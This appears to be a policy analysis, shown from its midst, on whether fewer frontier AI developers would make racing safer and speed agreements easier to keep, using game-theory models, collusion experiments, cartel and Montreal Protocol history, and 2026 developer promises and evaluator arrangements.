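The table lists the assumptions that decide whether losing developers makes a race safer. Several can be true at once.

| Assumption | Source | Effect of having fewer developers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's precautions matter, and nobody knows any team's ability | Armstrong and colleagues | Less risk, unless skill matters so much that every team is already safe |
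| Everyone knows all abilities, and teams leave at random | Armstrong and colleagues | Less risk |
| Everyone knows all abilities, and the weakest team leaves | Armstrong and colleagues | No change while at least two teams remain |
| Each team knows only its own ability, and skill matters a lot | Armstrong and colleagues | Less risk in a large field, slightly more in a small one |
| All developers face the same unknown limit and fear catastrophe more than they want to win | Polborn | More risk, until only one is left |
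| All developers face the same unknown limit and want to win far more than they fear catastrophe | Polborn | Slightly more risk down to about four, then less |
| Each lab adds a separate danger | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Less risk |
| All labs share their findings at once | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | No change in speed |
| The survivors inherit a fixed pool of resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Less risk |
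| The race is short, and unsafe teams risk a moderate to high chance of losing everything | Han and colleagues, extended here to five teams | More reason to be careful |
| Customers punish minor errors by businesses that use AI | Tsoy | Probably less investment in safety, if fewer such businesses compete |
| Firms can wait and learn from a rival's mistakes | Choi and colleagues | Less reason to wait |

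## Whether fewer developers keep agreements better

Each developer that agrees to slow down can gain by breaking the agreement while the others comply. In most of the race models, developers choose their speed or safety only once. Real developers face the choice again every few months, so they can threaten to resume racing if one of them cheats. That threat works better in a small group, but how quickly cheating is detected can matter more than the number of developers.

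### When the threat of a race is enough

Suppose n companies sell the same product and have agreed to charge a high price. Together they earn Π each period, so each earns Π/n. A company that charges slightly less than the others takes all the customers and earns almost Π. In the next period the others notice and cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

Let δ be what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. A company that keeps the agreement gets Π/n now, δΠ/n in the next period, δ²Π/n in the one after, and so on, which adds up to Π/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating brings in Π once. Keeping the agreement therefore pays when

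Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two companies, each must value the next period at least 0.50 times as much as the present one to resist cheating. The minimum rises to 0.67 with three companies and 0.83 with six, because a member of a larger group gives up a smaller share of the profits by cheating.

The same reasoning applies to developers that agree to test every model for six weeks before release. A cheater releases early and wins customers until its rivals stop waiting too. The "period" is the time the rivals take to notice and respond. If they need three months and discount future profits at 10% a year, δ is about 0.98, and as many as 42 developers could keep the agreement. Reducing their number from nine to five would then not change whether they could keep it.

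AI developers may have less to gain from future cooperation, because their contest could end soon. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each month that it ends, for example because governments take over the leading projects. If rivals need three months to catch a cheater, δ falls to 0.71, so three developers could keep the agreement but four could not. If they need only one month, δ is 0.89 and nine developers could keep it. In this example, catching cheaters two months sooner helps as much as removing six of nine developers.

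Cheating could also end the contest by itself. A developer that raced in secret might gain such a large lead that its rivals could no longer punish it. Let w be the chance of this, and suppose the winner then keeps the whole market. Cheating is now worth Π + wδΠ/(1 − δ), and keeping the agreement pays only when

1/n ≥ 1 − δ + wδ

The last column of the table gives the highest value of w at which the agreement survives, assuming δ is 0.95.

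| Developers | Lowest δ if cheating cannot win the contest | Pairs that must check each other | Highest w the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 15 | 12% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 36 | 6% |

The possibility of gaining a decisive lead by cheating strengthens the case for a small group, unless that possibility is too high. If cheating has a 50% chance of winning the whole market, even two developers can't keep the agreement. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game that companies play only once, which would remove much of their reason to cooperate.

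Head starts may matter less than that. In Gan's illustrative calibration from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. By the same formula, a three-month lead raises it only to about 38%.

Smaller groups also have fewer members to check. If every developer had to verify every other, six developers would form 15 pairs, five times as many as the 3 pairs formed by three developers. A shared evaluator would reduce this advantage, because visiting six companies is only twice the work of visiting three.

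### Group size in the laboratory

Economists have tested the effect of group size by paying people to run imaginary companies. In the most common design, each player decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Players collude if they hold production below the level each would choose if they considered only their own profit.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared groups of two, three, four and five under the same rules. Pairs sometimes colluded. Groups of three tended to produce as much as theory predicts for companies that do not cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants. It found less collusion in groups of three than in pairs, and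 even less in groups of four.

Extra time does not seem to help larger groups sustain collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let the players continue for 1,200 periods. Pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

These results support reducing the field to two or three developers more than they support having five instead of nine, since groups of four and five already fail to collude. But group size itself may not explain the results. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) point out that adding a company to these markets also changes what each player can gain. They measure the incentive to collude by dividing the extra profit from colluding, compared with not cooperating, by the extra profit from cheating on a colluding group. In the usual design this ratio is 0.89 for two companies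 and 0.64 for four, so pairs have a stronger incentive to collude.

They therefore adjusted the effect of rivals' production on each company's price, so that the ratio was 0.64 for groups of two, three and four. The 264 participants played 20 rounds with the same opponents. Group size no longer affected average production or profit. Choices varied more in pairs than in larger groups, with more that were very cooperative and more that were very competitive.

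Losing a developer could still have an effect, because in a real market it would change the incentives too. But this suggests that a policy could get the same benefit by changing the incentives directly. In the pricing example, n appears in the condition only because a cheater earns n times its usual profit. If releasing a model early doubled a developer's profit for one period, whatever the number of rivals, the minimum δ would be 0.50 for nine developers as well as for two.

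A second kind of experiment, the public goods game, may resemble safety more closely. Each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe a 1988 study by Mark Isaac and James Walker in which contributions fell when groups grew from four people to ten. Contributions did not fall when the researchers kept each person's return from a contribution the same for both group sizes.

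Small groups do have an advantage when the least careful member determines the result for everyone, as in Polborn's model of racing. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, players chose a level of effort, and everyone's pay depended on the lowest level chosen in their group. Groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the lowest possible effort, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest. A group of nine developers falls between these sizes.

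Players in most of these experiments cannot talk to each other, but AI developers can, at least about safety. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets with and without communication. Talking raised profits at every group size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. Pairs gained less because they often cooperate without talking. The failure of groups of four that cannot talk is therefore a poor guide to what four developers could achieve in regular meetings. These markets also differ from AI development in that no player could win a decisive lead or cause a disaster.

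### What cartels reveal

Members of a price-fixing cartel have to keep their agreement without help from a court. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer studied 606 price-fixing cases that the US Justice Department brought between 1910 and 1972, and the median case involved eight companies. Eight companies can therefore agree on prices, though many cartels break down because members cheat.

Detected cartels are a biased sample, however. Two or three companies may be able to keep prices high without ever discussing them, which leaves no evidence and may not even be illegal. Large cartels also have more people who might confess. If each member independently had a 5% chance of reporting the cartel in a given year, the authorities would discover 14% of three-member cartels and 37% of nine-member cartels. With 100 three-member cartels and 50 nine-member cartels, they would find about 14 small ones and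 18 large ones that year, even though small cartels were twice as common.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because investigators may look hardest at concentrated industries, where they expect collusion, and may never notice a cartel that collapses within months. So although the median of eight makes it hard to argue that five or nine is too many, it does not show which group size is best at keeping agreements.

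Unlike cartels, developers can also publish their safety agreements. Whistleblowers threaten a cartel's survival, but they would help to enforce a safety agreement by reporting secret training runs, and a larger group of developers has more employees who might do so.

### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, is a hopeful example of a concentrated industry accepting costly limits. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Five American companies made most of the US supply, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in production, and the following year DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Almost every country later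 joined the treaty.

The small number of CFC producers cannot explain why agreement came in 1987. The industry was about as concentrated in the late 1970s, yet for more than a decade the producers opposed further limits and did not agree on any among themselves. Other things changed in the meantime: British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, American producers faced the prospect of strict national rules that would not bind foreign competitors, and substitutes began to look feasible. The same companies could make the substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs and would sell only if everyone had to give up CFCs.

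The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which reduced the gain from cheating. Having few producers probably made the transition easier. Governments could negotiate with them directly, and more than a dozen producers from several countries shared the cost of testing the substitutes for toxicity. But the producers accepted limits once governments imposed them on everyone, which is closer to a common rule than a voluntary agreement.

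Violations were also unusually easy to detect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They did this by measuring the air, without access to any factory. A secret AI model leaves no comparable trace, and no safer product is ready to replace the most capable models, even at a higher price.

### Two firms that share the danger

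A breach of the CFC treaty mostly harmed the public. An AI disaster might also destroy the companies that caused it, which gives them a reason to hold back even without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh use a model with two developers to study when that reason is strong enough to restrain them.

Two firms choose how fast to improve their models, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (a race), and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The better of the two models poses no danger as long as it stays within what current safety knowledge can make safe. Beyond that point, it creates an ongoing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the model gets further ahead of safety knowledge. The firms are "pacing" if they advance together at speed g.

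A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Each firm's profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the rate of disaster is lower than that, both firms prefer racing despite the danger, so they have no reason to agree to pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also loses its lead. If the rate of disaster is between these two values, each firm will pace if the other paces and race if the other races. If it is above (1 − g)α, endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because the firm in front would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races.

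The table uses one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The risk in the first column is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as harmful as it is in the model.

| Risk of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

At a risk of 0.9, two firms that start level would each be 16% better off pacing than racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races is 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. Both firms can therefore want the same agreement and still race, because neither trusts the other to slow down. The threat from the pricing example solves this problem. If both firms promise to race forever after any breach, and believe each other, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

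Faster progress in safety makes an agreement easier to reach. When the risk is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the risk at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.1. Firms that care more about the future are also more likely to pace. The paper includes only the firms' own losses, so executives who also cared about everyone else's would find an agreement easier to keep.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's model only when it is deployed, after a lag L. A cheater can build up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. If the firms think racing carries a low risk, pacing is impossible whatever the lag, and if they think the risk is high, pacing is possible at any lag. In between, pacing is possible only if the lag is short, and the longest workable lag shrinks as the risk falls. With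 the numbers above, their formula allows a lag of up to 0.61 of the model's time units at a constant risk of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a risk of 0.6.

Reducing the number of competitors to two therefore does not guarantee restraint. The model cannot show whether three firms would do worse, but Gan's model suggests one way they might. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals follow if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows down too. With three, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times. Setting an example is therefore more likely to work in a small group. However, rivals that would ignore or exploit a small slowdown may still respond to a much larger one.

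### What developers promised in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave the same way at intermediate risk when they expect a rival to race. The promise bound only one company, so its failure is little evidence of how many companies could keep an agreement.

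In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The statement did not commit any company to slowing down, but it suggests that many employees would support an agreement and that some might report a breach.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked the companies themselves to slow down together. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Anthropic had. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave Meta's own delay as an example of restraint, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, a news report from that month.

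All three men's companies signed the White House accord 17 days after the essay. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, a team that checks them, outside audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes Zuckerberg speaking in favour of these layers of auditing at the White House. The accord sets no limit on speed, so he could support it and still doubt the need for a slowdown.

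| Promise | Companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Dropped in February |
| Admit evaluators with access like employees' | Anthropic and OpenAI | Begun at Anthropic, more limited at OpenAI |
| Slow the improvement of capabilities | Endorsed by the heads of four companies | No agreed limit |
| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | All six signatories of the accord | Deadlines in December and January |

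The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set dates for some of these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same date. The agreement has lasted two months and become more specific, but nobody yet knows whether all six companies will comply. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so a careless one could meet the deadline with weak controls.

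Anthropic was the first to act on the promise about evaluators. In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says the arrangement fulfills the White House accord, which calls for less. If Mowshowitz is right, even an agreement between two companies has weakened within ten weeks, though OpenAI calls the arrangement only the first phase.

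### What outsiders can see

In a review that was separate from the evaluators' arrangement and began before it, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic was clearly not slowing down on its own, but the estimate does not prove that it broke a promise, because much of the period came before Amodei's essay and the company had not agreed to any particular speed.

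Much of the acceleration was hidden from other companies. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to argue. This delay in what rivals can see is the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a rival relying on public test scores could notice a breach only after the cheater had gained a lead.

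Giving evaluators access shortens the lag only if they can tell rivals something useful. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could show others how to go faster.

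Both concerns are reasonable, and they make agreements about speed harder to verify than agreements about price. A company can show its rivals a price list without helping them lower their own costs, but showing them why its research has sped up would help them speed up too. An evaluator with access to several companies could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each had stayed within an agreed limit. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have no agreed limit for it to check.

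### Numbers and other obstacles

The number of American developers does not seem to have been the main obstacle to coordination in 2026. All five on the wide count signed the White House accord within weeks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have discussed a limit on speed among themselves. The number of developers was about the same in February, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in September, when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. The group made some agreements and not others while its size hardly changed, much as CFC producers did before and after 1987.

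Whether developers keep an agreement depends more on what they promised than on how many of them there are. Audits are a small burden for a leading developer and do not let a rival overtake it. A developer that agrees to a slower pace could lose its lead, and nobody has yet defined the pace, arranged to verify it or set a penalty for exceeding it. Antitrust law is another obstacle. These problems would remain with only three developers.

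Disagreement about the danger makes coordination harder, and a smaller group could partly avoid it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk, but Zuckerberg and Amodei apparently judge it differently. A company that thinks the risk is low will expect to gain from racing, and a larger group is more likely to include such a company. Removing Meta might therefore make it easier for the others to agree. Compliance costs are unlikely to drive out a company that rich, but better evidence about the danger could change its executives' views.

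Foreign developers limit what consolidation in the United States could achieve. A single remaining American developer would still be racing the Chinese ones. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where only two governments would need to agree. Both would still need to believe the danger was high enough and be able to detect a secret project in time.

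The number of developers would be a more convincing explanation for failed coordination if the leading companies agreed on a verified limit and smaller rivals then undermined it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could test this by adopting a limit for a few months and letting METR report whether each had kept to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so companies further behind could keep developing until they caught up. At that point, the leaders would find out whether Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer was willing to join them.
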